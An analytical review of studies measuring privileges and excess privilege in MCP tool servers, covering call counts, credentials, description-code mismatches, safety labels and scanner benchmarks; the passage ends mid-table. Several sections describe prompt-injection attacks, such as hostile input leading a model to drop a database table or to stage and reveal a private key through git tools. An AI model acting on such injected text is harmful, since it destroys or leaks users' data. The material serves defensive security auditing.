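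The 200 servers contain 2,923 tools and 8,148 privileged calls, or 40.74 calls per server and 2.79 per tool. The paper gives an average of 14.38 tools per server, but 2,923 divided by 200 is 14.6. It does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

A bigger uncertainty is that Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they count a privileged call that several tools share. The average tool can reach 2.79 privileged calls if they count a shared call once for each tool, and more if they count it once for the whole server. The invented server would score 5/3 (about 1.7) calls per tool by the first method and 3/3 (1) by the second.

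### One server with over 2,000 calls

Privileged calls are also distributed very unevenly around the average of 41 per server. The largest server in the sample is the official one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with more than 400 tools, 400,000 lines of code and 2,000 privileged calls. It accounts for about a seventh of the sample's tools and a quarter of its privileged calls. The other 199 servers average fewer than 31 calls.

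A random sample of 200 from the 1,609 servers had only about a one-in-eight chance of including the AWS server, and a sample without it would probably have averaged nearer 30 privileged calls per server. The same problem affects the estimate of about 65,000 privileged calls in all 1,609 servers, which assumes that the unsampled servers have the same average as the sample. If none of them is nearly as large as the AWS server, the total is closer to 52,000.

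The AWS server may also have a large effect on the mix of privileges. The cloud-management class contains only 565 calls in the whole sample, so more than 1,400 of the AWS calls must belong to other classes. Zhang and colleagues do not publish a breakdown by server, so readers cannot tell which classes these are.

The AWS server may not be a single server. Zhang and colleagues cite a code repository that AWS describes as "a suite of specialized MCP servers", most of which users can install separately. AWS's *Available MCP Servers* lists 61 servers, including separate ones for prices, databases and support cases. Zhang and colleagues do not state that they counted the whole repository as one server, but their total of more than 400 tools suggests that they did.

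If so, no ordinary user gives a model all 2,000 calls at once. Someone who installs the pricing server gets only the tools for looking up prices. Dividing the calls among 61 servers gives about 33 each, which is close to the average for the rest of the sample. Counting those servers separately would lower the average for the full sample to about 31.

AWS is the extreme case, but 14 other servers also have more than 100 privileged calls each. Even if those 14 barely exceed 100, the fifteen servers together have at least 3,400 calls, or over 40% of the total. The remaining 185 servers therefore average fewer than 26 calls each. Zhang and colleagues do not report a median, but they mention that many servers have between 10 and 20 calls.

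The definition of privilege matters about as much as these outliers, since the full sample's average is only 24.4 without public internet retrieval.

### The number of tools

The number of tools per server is similarly uneven. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 39.5% of servers have five tools or fewer and 35.5% have more than 15, including nine servers with more than 50.

An independent sample shows much the same pattern. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines 400 servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry, limited to JavaScript packages that run on the user's own machine. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, with a mean of 14.2 per server and a median of 8. The largest server had 300 tools, and the two largest together raise the mean from about 12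 to 14.

Larger collections have fewer tools per server on average. Stein's 19,388 servers have about 9.2 tools each, and the 10,121 servers that Zha and colleagues analysed have about 8.9. These figures suggest that a typical server has fewer than ten tools. At Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.79 privileged calls per tool, a server with eight tools would have about 22, roughly half the headline figure. This estimate is rough because large servers may also have more calls per tool, as the AWS server does with around five.

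### Can an attacker find everything in one server?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to worry about servers with many privileges. The first is that tools in the same server are poorly isolated. They often share memory and environment variables, so a flaw in one tool can expose the others. The more privileges are available, the greater the damage.

Their second reason is that a server with many tools may contain everything needed for an attack that combines several of them.

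The second argument is logically sound, but it depends on the variety of privileges rather than their number. A single tool that runs arbitrary code, such as `run_tests`, can be enough to let an attacker read a private file, while fifty tools that only search public websites are not.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools in 1,360 servers for abilities that match the three in the "lethal trifecta". It first classified the tools from their descriptions, then tested the candidates by running them. It confirmed at least one of the abilities in 370 servers (27%), exactly two in seven servers, and all three in only two servers.

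A server can have many tools but few kinds of risky ability. In this study, one server had 65 tools, and the researchers confirmed that 18 of them could bring in outside text. This was the only risky ability they confirmed on that server.

The true number of servers with all three abilities is probably higher than two, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that the researchers could not easily get, and others needed complicated setups or did not run reliably. Judging by their descriptions, 5,666 tools had at least one ability, but the tests confirmed only 1,062. Some of the remaining tools were probably harmless, while others may have failed only because the test environment lacked a service they needed. Even so, the result is little evidence that attackers can usually find all three abilities in one server. Combinations across servers are probably more common.

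### How common is each kind of privilege?

Li and colleagues counted how many servers use each of their four types of resource, and network and system calls were by far the most common. An auditor needs such counts because averages do not show how many servers can run commands or use the network.

Li and colleagues also compare servers by popularity, and conclude that less popular servers tend to use dangerous functions more aggressively. They base this on a table in which projects with 0 to 10 stars account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the numbers in this table appear to be servers, not calls:

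- The totals for the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study.
- The network, system, file and memory columns add up to exactly 1,438, 1,237, 613 and 25, the numbers of servers with each kind of call.
- In the first row, the four kinds of call add up to 2,290, which is more than the row's total of 1,837. This is impossible if the total counts calls of these four kinds, but it makes sense for servers, because one server can have several kinds.

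The group with the fewest stars therefore has the highest total simply because it contains 72% of the servers. Dividing each number by the servers in its row gives a fairer comparison:

| GitHub stars | Servers | Network | System | File | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% | 1% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% | 1% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% | 2% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% | 4% |
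| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |

System and file calls become more common as popularity rises, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues conclude. The last two rows contain few servers, but the difference is already clear in the third row. Network calls, by contrast, are more common in the least popular group than in the next two.

Popular servers are not necessarily more dangerous. They may simply contain more code, and counting whether a project has any system calls makes larger projects look worse. Suppose that every 1,000 lines of code have a 20% chance of containing a system call, independently of the rest. A project of *n* thousand lines then has at least one with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for 1,000 lines and 89% for 10,000, although both projects use system calls at the same rate.

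Servers differ more than enough in size for this to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, about a third of the servers had fewer than 500 lines of code, while 25 had more than 10,000. Li and colleagues' name matching makes the effect stronger because it also covers code unrelated to the tools. A better comparison would count the privileged calls each tool can reach and group the results by stars. Zhang and colleagues have data of this kind but do not break it down by popularity.

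Li and colleagues' figures for different types of server may have the same problem. They report that developer tools use sensitive functions the most, with 626 calls, but 626 may again be a count of servers rather than calls. The columns for server types do not add up to the study's totals, so the shares cannot be recalculated with confidence.

### The same servers under different vocabularies

The choice of vocabulary also affects how common a privilege seems. Bühler and colleagues generated two sets of manifests for the same 296 servers from the PulseMCP directory, one in their own vocabulary and one in Android's. The servers had between 59 and 63,215 stars.

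The next table compares both sets with the shares for the 221 servers in Li and colleagues' study that had more than 100 stars.

| Privilege | Li and colleagues, over 100 stars | Bühler and colleagues, own vocabulary | Bühler and colleagues, Android vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 54% | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Reading files | 56% for any file call | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| Writing files | Included above | 49.3% | 40.8% |

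The last two columns describe the same code, but the share of servers that read files differs by 24 percentage points. One likely reason is that Android's storage permissions cover shared storage, and apps can read their own private files without them. The model may have applied this distinction to tool servers. Some of the difference could also be random variation between runs.

The network access figures from Li and colleagues and Bühler and colleagues also differ greatly, although both columns cover fairly popular servers. Li and colleagues' fixed list may miss a server that contacts a cloud service through the provider's own library, whereas a language model can easily detect from the documentation that the server needs the network. The lower figure is therefore probably an undercount.

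System privileges are harder to compare. Li and colleagues found system calls in 75% of the servers with more than 100 stars, while Bühler and colleagues found that few servers execute commands. Both results could hold if many of the system calls only read settings, since Li and colleagues count environment configuration as a system resource. But the examples they list, such as `os.system()` and `subprocess.call()`, all manage or start processes. They do not publish the full list of calls, so it is unclear how many of the servers they studied can run a command.

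### Why the figures cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine the three studies into one estimate for all tool servers, but they differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Bühler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 200 drawn at random from 1,609 with more than 20 stars | 2,562 from MCP Market, mostly with 10 stars or fewer | 296 of the most-starred on PulseMCP |
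| Result for each server | Number of privileged calls | Whether the code contains each kind of call | Whether the server needs each capability |
| Who or what identifies privileges | A language model, then human reviewers | A fixed list of names | A language model |
| Code that no tool can reach | Excluded | Included | Depends on the model's reading |

Some of these differences would not matter if the researchers had published the results for each server in a common form. An analyst could then, for example, turn Zhang and colleagues' counts into yes-or-no answers by marking every server with at least one call in a class. But the paper gives only the total for each class, so its 902 command-execution calls could come from a few servers or from most of the sample. Yes-or-no answers cannot be converted into counts.

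The samples may also overlap, so a combined total could count a popular server three times. Only Li and colleagues' study includes servers with 10 stars or fewer, the largest group, so the other two studies cannot be used to check its results for that group.

Readers can also mistake vulnerability counts for permission footprints. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) analysed 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars and reported 15,962 findings, or about 72 per server. These findings are possible weaknesses, such as missing authorisation checks and database queries that an attacker could alter. They are not privileges, so this average is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' average of 41.

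Kumar and colleagues limit the influence of very large servers by using the logarithm of the number of findings, log₁₀(*N* + 1), when they calculate each repository's risk score. This gives about 3.3 for a repository with 2,000 findings and 1.3 for one with 20, so the first does not count 100 times as much as the second. An audit of privileges could use the same method, or report the median next to the mean.

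### Published servers and servers in use

All these figures describe published code, some of which does not run. In Afsar's sample, 150 of the 400 servers failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials or an unavailable package. A source-code audit would still count the privileged calls in such a server, even though nobody could use its tools in that state. Afsar tried to start each server only once, so some of the failures may have been temporary.

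Popular servers are more likely to start. Afsar could start 16 of 24 servers (67%) from a hand-picked set of reference and popular community projects, compared with 49% of the random sample under the same test. Servers that won't start are therefore probably a bigger problem for Li and colleagues' results than for the two studies that required a minimum number of stars or chose the most popular projects.

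The averages also give a server with ten users the same weight as one with a million, so they may not reflect large changes in what people install. In Stein's download data, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, rather than for reading or reasoning, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let a model control a browser or a whole computer. Such a tool may have only a few privileged calls in its code, so the average number of these calls per server could stay the same while users gave models much more authority.

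## How can an audit tell whether a server has more privilege than it needs?

A permission footprint shows how much a server can do, but not whether that is too much. To find excess privilege, an auditor has to compare the footprint with something else. There are four sets to work with:

| Set | What it contains | Where to look | For `close_issue` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Everything the server's credentials and user account permit | Token settings, setup instructions, the account that runs the server | Whatever the token permits in the tracker and the user's account permits on the computer |
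| Used | Everything the tools' code can do with some arguments | The source code | Read the token and close any issue |
| Declared | Everything the developer discloses about the tools | Descriptions, labels, manifests | "Close one issue in the tracker" |
| Needed | Everything the task requires | The purpose for which someone installed the server | Close the issues the user has fixed |

Comparing the sets can reveal three faults, each with its own remedy:

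- If the granted set is larger than the used set, the extra authority plays no part in normal operation, but anyone who steals the token or takes over the process gets it too. The user can fix this by issuing a narrower token.
- If the used set is larger than the declared set, users and models choose tools on incomplete information. The developer has to correct the description or the code.
- If the used set is larger than the needed set, a misled model can do avoidable damage through code that works exactly as written. The developer has to remove a tool or restrict its arguments.

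A server can pass one comparison and fail another. If a tool runs any shell command and the developer describes it accurately, the granted, used and declared sets match, but someone who installed the server to check the weather needs almost none of those permissions.

### One privileged call per tool

Zhang and colleagues look for excess privilege by counting privileged calls. They argue that a tool should ideally have one function and make one privileged call, so the average of 2.79 per tool suggests that many tools break the principle of least privilege.

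But many ordinary functions need several privileged calls. `get_issue` reads a token and then sends a request with it, which is two privileged calls if reading the token counts. A tool that attaches a log file to an issue has to read a local file and send a web request, and both count under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Applying the rule strictly could even make a server more dangerous. If the author split `get_issue` into one tool per privileged call, the first tool would have to return the secret token to the model, which would then pass it to the second tool to send the request. When one tool makes both calls, the model never receives the token.

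A count of one doesn't show that a tool is safe either, since `run_tests` makes only one privileged call.

Without the unusually large AWS server, the average number of calls per tool falls from 2.79 to about 2.4. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the count for each tool, so readers cannot tell how many tools make more than one call. A high count is a good reason to read a tool's code, but the auditor still has to find a call that the tool's function does not require, such as a web request in a tool that only formats text.

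### How servers get their authority

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how each of their 200 servers obtains permission to act:

| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API token | 95 | 47.5% |
| User consent only | 85 | 42.5% |
| Password | 9 | 4.5% |
| OAuth | 6 | 3.0% |
| Other | 5 | 2.5% |

An API token is a secret string that a service issues and accepts in place of a login. With OAuth, the server gets a temporary token limited to certain permissions from the service. "User consent only" means the server has no authorisation step of its own and relies on the host to ask the user before each call.

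According to the paper's abstract, 52% of "privilege validations" rely on API tokens and passwords and so fail to follow least privilege. The 52% refers to 104 of the 200 servers (95 with tokens and nine with passwords), not to a share of the 8,148 privileged calls. Those 104 servers make up 90% of the 115 that have some explicit form of authorisation.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why tokens tend to be too broad. Many services let one token call every function they offer. GitHub distinguishes between public and private repositories, but creating tokens is tedious, so many users choose one that covers everything and never expires. In one case they cite, an attacker used an overly broad GitHub token to copy a user's private code into a public repository.

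These are plausible reasons to expect excess privilege, but the 52% does not measure it. A user may be able to create an API token that can only read issues in one project, while a developer can use OAuth to request every permission a service has. A password can also carry limited rights if it belongs to a read-only database account. To establish excess, the auditor has to compare the actual token's permissions with the calls in the code. The source code doesn't contain those permissions because they depend on choices the user makes when creating the token.

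The figure also leaves out the 85 servers that rely on consent alone, some of which may have the most excess privilege. Many of them run on the user's computer with all the rights of the user's account, and they have no token whose permissions could be narrowed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low numbers for the other methods to practical difficulties. Many services now require a second login step after the password, which an automated server cannot complete. OAuth requires the service to run an authorisation server, so a tool server's developer cannot introduce it alone.

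The "other" group includes the best examples of narrow grants. AWS gives its tool server its own permissions, as a separate participant in the cloud account. In some sensitive cases, the server can change only data it wrote itself. Unlike most open-source developers, a company can do this because it controls both the server and the service behind it.

Even a carefully chosen token can grant a tool more privilege than it uses, because all the tools in a server often share it. In the invented server, `close_issue` needs a token that can change issues, and `get_issue` uses the same token although it only reads issues. Removing that excess privilege would require two tokens or two servers.

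### Accounts for database servers

A server's setup instructions are some evidence of the privileges users grant it, because many people will follow them. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them in *MAP* to look for excess privilege in servers that connect a model to an SQL database. They identified 272 such servers among 10,862 in two public collections and obtained the code for 254.

They used the same three classes to sort the privileges requested in each server's setup material and the operations visible in its code.

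| Class | Operations |
|---|---|
| Read-only | `SELECT` |
| Write | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` |
| Admin | `CREATE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `TRUNCATE`, managing roles, unrestricted access |

A server counts as over-provisioned if its setup material requests a higher class than its code requires. For example, if the code only contains `SELECT` statements but the instructions tell the user to connect as `root`, the request is two classes too high.

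By this test, 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) requested more privilege than they needed. Forty-seven explicitly requested root, superuser or `ALL PRIVILEGES`, and 31 of those contained only `SELECT` and `INSERT` operations. One server recommended a superuser account although its code only read three tables of metadata.

Ma and colleagues also found working credentials written into the code of 46 servers (18.1%), including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. This is a separate problem from excess privilege, but it makes excess privilege more serious because anyone who reads the code can try the credentials.

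One demonstration of the danger of excess privilege used a server that was supposed to produce reports but connected through an administrator's account. Hostile text in the model's input caused it to select a `DROP TABLE` operation, and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's log recorded the operation as authorised because the account had permission to delete tables.

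The 81.5% figure is much stronger evidence of excess privilege than the 52% figure, because it comes from comparing a grant with the code. Two features of the method could still make the 81.5% too high or too low.

The comparison omits queries that exist only at runtime. Suppose a server has a general tool, `run_query(sql)`, and the only SQL statement in its code is a `SELECT` that lists the tables. The visible code is classed as read-only, but the model can send `DROP TABLE` through the tool. If the instructions request an administrator's account, the server appears over-provisioned even though its tools can use the whole grant. The server may well have more authority than its task needs, but it has no more than its tools can use, so a narrower account would remove some of the tool's functions. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the 254 servers have a tool like this.

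Sorting access into three classes can also miss excess privilege. A server that reads one table through an account that can read the whole database passes the test, because the access it needs and the access it has are both read-only. The same account might expose salaries or medical records that the server has no reason to read.

A request for a superuser account can also match what the code does. Of the 47 servers that requested one, Ma and colleagues got 33 to run, and 11 of these contained administrative operations, which are in the same class as the request. So at most 36 of the 207 over-provisioned servers explicitly requested a superuser account, and most of the excess privilege takes a less obvious form.

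### Comparing descriptions with code

A tool's description is the main thing a model has to go on when it chooses a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built an analyser called DCIChecker to test whether these descriptions are accurate. It treats a tool's name, argument schema and written description together as its declaration, and reports an inconsistency if either of these conditions holds:

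- claimed function ≠ actual function
- actual effects ⊄ declared effects

The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in", so the code and the description are inconsistent if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. The code does not have to produce every effect that the description mentions.

DCIChecker covers Python servers. It finds each tool's entry point and follows calls through the project's own functions to a depth of three. It collects this code, lists the sensitive calls with their arguments where it can work them out, and leaves out routine libraries such as `json`. It then gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in up to three steps:

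1. One prompt asks whether the description and code are consistent.
2. Another asks whether they are inconsistent.
3. If the two answers differ, a further prompt presents both sets of reasons and asks for a decision.

The method uses opposite prompts because the wording of the question influences the model's answer. On 400 real tools that people had checked, the model found only 47% of the inconsistencies with the first prompt. With the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong.

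Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It could not compare 2,170 of the tools because they had no description. Some developers may not realise that a Python tool without documentation text ends up with no description. Of the remaining 17,030 tools, 1,907 (11.2%) were inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

A minority of these inconsistencies involve hidden privilege. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that claims a function the code lacks. Such a tool may fail at its task, but it has less authority than the developer declared. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the inconsistencies, or about 470 tools, just under 3% of the tools compared. Some of the other inconsistent tools also have undeclared functions that use extra privileges.

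The examples show how much a description can leave out:

| Description | What the code also does, or does instead |
|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to Markdown | Uploads the file to an external service |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key from the environment to the reply |
| Saves generated code to a file | Makes the file executable |
| Submits an order to a currency exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |

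The last example is an exaggerated claim, but it matters for a permission audit because the missing function is a safeguard. A user might let a model trade only because the description mentions an approval step. An auditor who looked only for undeclared privileges would miss the problem because the developer did declare that the tool submits orders.

DCIChecker's published recall of 97.5% is probably too high for the full collection. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had called inconsistent and 200 that it had called consistent. They found eight errors in the first group and five in the second. But the full collection contains 15,123 supposedly consistent tools, nearly eight times as many as the inconsistent ones. The rates from the sample give:

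- correct reports: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- missed inconsistencies: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This estimate suggests that about 13% of the tools with descriptions are inconsistent, slightly more than the published 11.2%. It is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

An accurate description doesn't mean that a tool has the right amount of privilege, and it rarely gives an auditor enough detail to check individual permissions. "Close one issue in the tracker" is a fair description of `close_issue`, but it does not mention the token. A manifest could list such details, but it is useful for this check only if the developer writes it independently of the code. A manifest generated from the code repeats the used set, so comparing the two can reveal the generator's mistakes but not undeclared privileges.

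### Read-only and destructive labels

MCP also lets developers declare some of a tool's behaviour in a form that software can read. The annotations mentioned earlier include four yes-or-no labels, and Model Context Protocol defines a cautious default for each:

| Label | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, not just additions | Yes |
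| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | Yes |

In the invented server, the author could reasonably label `get_issue` as read-only and `run_tests` as destructive. A client could then run `get_issue` without asking the user and show a warning before `run_tests`. The labels don't name files, accounts or services, so they are much less detailed than a manifest.

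A server can mislabel its tools, so during the design of the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. As a compromise, the project called every label a hint and let each client decide how much to trust it.

An auditor who has the source code can check each tool's labels against it. For example, if a developer labels `close_issue` as read-only, the PATCH request in its call path contradicts the label. This is one of the easier comparisons to automate, provided the analyser has classified the calls separately for each tool.

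In Afsar's random sample of local servers, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no labels for an audit to check. Developers labelled either every tool in a server or none, with 72 servers fully labelled and 122 unlabelled.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. Labels appeared much more common there, with at least one on 74% of the tools, partly because a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and fully labelled all of them. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%.

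The destructive label was present on 65.8% of tools, but it is meaningless for read-only tools. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive label that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. Trofimov and Novikov did not compare the labels with the tools' code, so these figures do not measure how many labels are wrong.

Yao and colleagues classed 21% of tools as destructive in their full count of 40 repositories. The gap between 3.1% and 21% suggests that developers often leave destructive tools unlabelled, but it is not an error rate because the two samples differ.

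Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server, and that another 20% have only the label. The split between these two groups is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88% for the first. A missing label is not a false declaration, because under the protocol's defaults a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive.

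Wrong labels seem to be less common. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool's labels marked it as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a host with a destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval, because it had one of those labels and the server did not ask for confirmation itself. The figure rises to at least 10.6% after counting the destructive tools that their rule-based program missed.

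Some of these labels may be defensible, since the models that judged the tools counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

The labels currently have little effect on approval. Yao and colleagues found that a destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41 open-source hosts they examined, because those hosts either asked for approval anyway or ignored the label.

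### Inferring which files a tool needs

Comparing a tool's privileges with its needs is harder, because developers rarely write those needs down. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer them for one kind of privilege, file access. Their system, MCP-FSD, estimates which files each tool should be able to reach, then tests whether the tool can read others.

They write Reach(*t*) for all the file operations an attacker could cause by influencing the arguments of tool *t*. *B*(*t*; *d*) stands for the file access justified by the tool's declaration and its deployment *d*, which includes the folder the user has chosen to work in. A tool has a fault if

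Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*; *d*)

Here Reach(*t*) corresponds to the used set and *B*(*t*; *d*) to the needed set, both limited to files. No document states *B* directly, so MCP-FSD estimates it in these steps:

1. It collects folders from the server's launch settings, such as the working directory or a `--root` option.
2. It finds the arguments in the tool's schema that can contain a file path.
3. It searches the tool's code for paths and notes whether the code reads or writes them.
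4. A language model drafts a list of permitted folders from the launch settings, the path arguments and the tool's description.
5. If the code needs files that the draft leaves out, such as its own libraries, MCP-FSD adds them.
6. It separates the folders the tool may write to from those it may only read.

One of the tools it examined was `git_add`, from Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. `git_add` stages files, which means that it marks them for the next commit and stores a copy of their contents. In condensed form, its code was:

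```python
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
repo.index.add(files)
```

MCP-FSD inferred that `git_add` needed to read its libraries and to read and write inside the repository. But `git_add` never checked that the entries in `files` were inside the repository. An attacker could get the model to stage a private key from elsewhere on the computer, then call `git_diff_staged`, which would return the key to the model.

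To confirm such a fault, MCP-FSD places a fake secret outside the permitted folders and runs three tests:

- The attack runs without a sandbox and must reveal the secret.
- A normal call runs in a sandbox that enforces the inferred limits and must succeed.
- The attack runs again in the sandbox and must fail to reveal the secret.

`git_add` met all three conditions. Its developers fixed it by passing the file list to Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository.

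A related fault in the same server shows that tools can need different boundaries. `git_init` could turn any writable folder into a repository, including `~/.ssh`, where many users keep their private keys. Later calls could stage and display the keys without leaving that repository, so a check that calls stayed inside it would have passed. `git_init` needed to be limited to the folder the user had chosen to work in. The developers removed the tool.

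### What MCP-FSD found

Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers and sorted 4,806 of them by function. They found that 787 of these (16.4%) had some ability to handle files although their main purpose was something else. They treat this only as a reason to look more closely. A server that gives a model long-term memory, for example, may need file access to save its notes.

The tests confirmed 150 cases in which a tool exceeded its inferred limits. A plain file path was enough for the attack in 144 of them. The other six required a specially prepared document, because the tool would have rejected a bare path before opening any file.

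These tests show that the access is possible, but they do not prove that the inferred limits are right, because many different limits would pass all three. For `git_add`, a policy that allowed the user's whole documents folder would also permit the normal call and block the fake secret, as long as the secret was outside that folder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the inferred limits are. An audit would report legitimate access as a fault if the limits were too narrow, and would miss real faults if they were too wide.

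The fifth step also makes the method partly circular. MCP-FSD adds paths to the permitted set because the code uses them. If a developer hard-coded an unnecessary read of a settings file into a tool, MCP-FSD could classify that read as required and allow it. The method is therefore better at finding arguments that give the model too much choice than at finding hard-coded operations that the tool never needed.

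Huang and colleagues rank the evidence for a tool's intended limits:

| Strength | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Strong | Explicit launch settings, documented working folders, checks the developer wrote to keep paths inside a folder |
| Medium | A constant in the code that names a storage folder |
| Weak | The tool's name, the working directory of a program it starts |

A faulty path check is strong evidence of excess privilege because it shows that the developer meant to restrict access. A name like `read_build_log` is weaker evidence because it suggests a purpose but does not establish which folders the tool may read. Of the 13 findings that Huang and colleagues reported to developers, 11 rested on evidence in the source code or configuration and two on the tools' stated purpose alone.

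The same reasoning applies to `run_tests` in the invented server. Its description refers to "the project's tests", but `path` can point to any folder. If the user launches the server in a project folder, that is fairly good evidence that tests elsewhere are outside its purpose. Restricting `path` to that folder would remove one kind of excess privilege, but it would not limit what the tests themselves do.

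### Purpose and the limits of code

The need for file access is easier to check, because launch settings and code contain traces of the working folder. Other needs may leave no trace. For example, the invented server's code doesn't show whether a particular user wants a model to close issues.

Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested MAP, which blocks database operations above a class chosen by the person deploying the server. To test it on 123 working servers, they had to choose the classes themselves, and they gave each server the lowest class that covered the operations in its code. Under that rule, no operation in the code can count as excessive. A reporting server with an unnecessary tool for deleting tables, for example, would receive the admin class.

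A developer can state what a server is for, but each user may need only part of what it does. For example, Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users of GitHub's server turn on its read-only mode. Those users don't need the tools that make changes, but other people may have installed the server mainly for those tools.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers build servers with narrow functions and keep tools that fetch information separate from tools that can do serious damage. This does not determine which tools a user needs, but it lets users leave out unneeded ones. With a single large server, they may have to accept every tool to get one.

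The table shows how the verdict on the invented server depends on the user:

| What the user wants | What this requires | What is excessive |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of certain issues | `get_issue` and a token that can only read | `close_issue`, `run_tests` and the token's right to change issues |
| Issues closed once one project's tests pass | All three tools | Test paths outside that project |
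| Tests for several projects | `run_tests` with paths in several folders | Both issue tools and the token |

Access to a test path outside the current project is excessive for someone who works on one project but necessary for someone who works on several, even though the code is the same for both.

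## How often are the findings right?

A finding about a call can mean that the call exists in the code, that a tool can reach it, or that an attacker can abuse it. Each claim needs its own test. Anyone can confirm that the call exists by reading the line. Confirming that a tool can reach it requires tracing the path from the entry point by hand, or running the tool and recording the call. Confirming that an attacker can abuse it requires trying an attack and observing the effect.

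In the invented server, for example, `run_tests` can start a process but has no command injection flaw. Reporting that call is therefore correct in a permission audit but a false alarm in a search for command injection. Most published tests of MCP analysers concern abuse, so their error rates do not directly apply to permission footprints.

### Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities

Hou and colleagues collected 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers from public advisories and security reports, then ran five analysers on them. One analyser, MCPScan from the Chinese company Ant Group, combines fixed rules with a language model.

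| Analyser | Vulnerabilities found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 of 32 | 93.8% |
| MCPScan | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| Snyk Code | 10 of 32 | 31.3% |
| Semgrep | 8 of 32 | 25.0% |
| CodeQL, default queries | 1 of 32 | 3.1% |

The set contains no safe cases, so it measures only recall. A program that flagged every line of code as vulnerable would find all 32 cases. The set is also small. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for MCP-BiFlow's recall would run from about 80% to 98%.

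The mix of cases affects the ranking too. Nineteen of the 32 involve running commands or code, ten involve files, two let an attacker choose where the server sends a request, and one involves a database. All 11 cases that MCPScan detected are among the first 19. At least six of the other 13 are of kinds that MCPScan does not cover, and the comparison counts them as misses.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) also used a set without safe cases. It describes a generator that produced 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with hostile instructions in their tool descriptions. A clean result from such a scanner is weak evidence about what a server's code does.

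### mcp-sec-audit's scores

The scanner mcp-sec-audit looks for capabilities rather than flaws, which makes it closer to a permission audit. Huang and colleagues tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, two in Python and seven in JavaScript. Its static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the JavaScript ones, which it cannot analyse.

In another test, the scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a benchmark of hostile tool descriptions based on 45 real servers. The paper also gives a detection rate of 100% for samples with "capability indicators", but this is close to circular, since the scanner works by searching for such indicators. The test doesn't show whether the scanner reported the right capabilities. Because it used tool descriptions, it also doesn't measure the error rate of the scanner's code analysis.

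The dynamic part runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and records what it does. It flagged all nine vulnerable servers, but five of them received exactly the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100. Their flaws had little in common:

- two servers passed on hostile instructions from outside content, one locally and one remotely;
- one offered malicious tools;
- one imitated the name of another package;
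- one used outdated packages.

The identical scores suggest that the scanner measured behaviour the servers shared, such as the files and connections any JavaScript server needs to start, rather than their flaws. Running a harmless JavaScript server through the same test would help settle this. If it also scored about 60, the nine detections would not be evidence that the scanner can distinguish dangerous servers from ordinary ones.

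### From candidates to confirmed vulnerabilities

Running an analyser on ordinary servers and reviewing its output gives some idea of how many findings are wrong. Hou and colleagues did this with MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. After they merged near-duplicates, 549 clusters of candidate findings remained, spread over 424 servers. In the first pass, reviewers marked 278 clusters as reportable, set aside 55 for further judgment and rejected 216, for these reasons:

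| Reason for rejection | Clusters |
|---|---|
| The user's input did not control where the request went | 122 |
| The target was fixed or came only from configuration | 53 |
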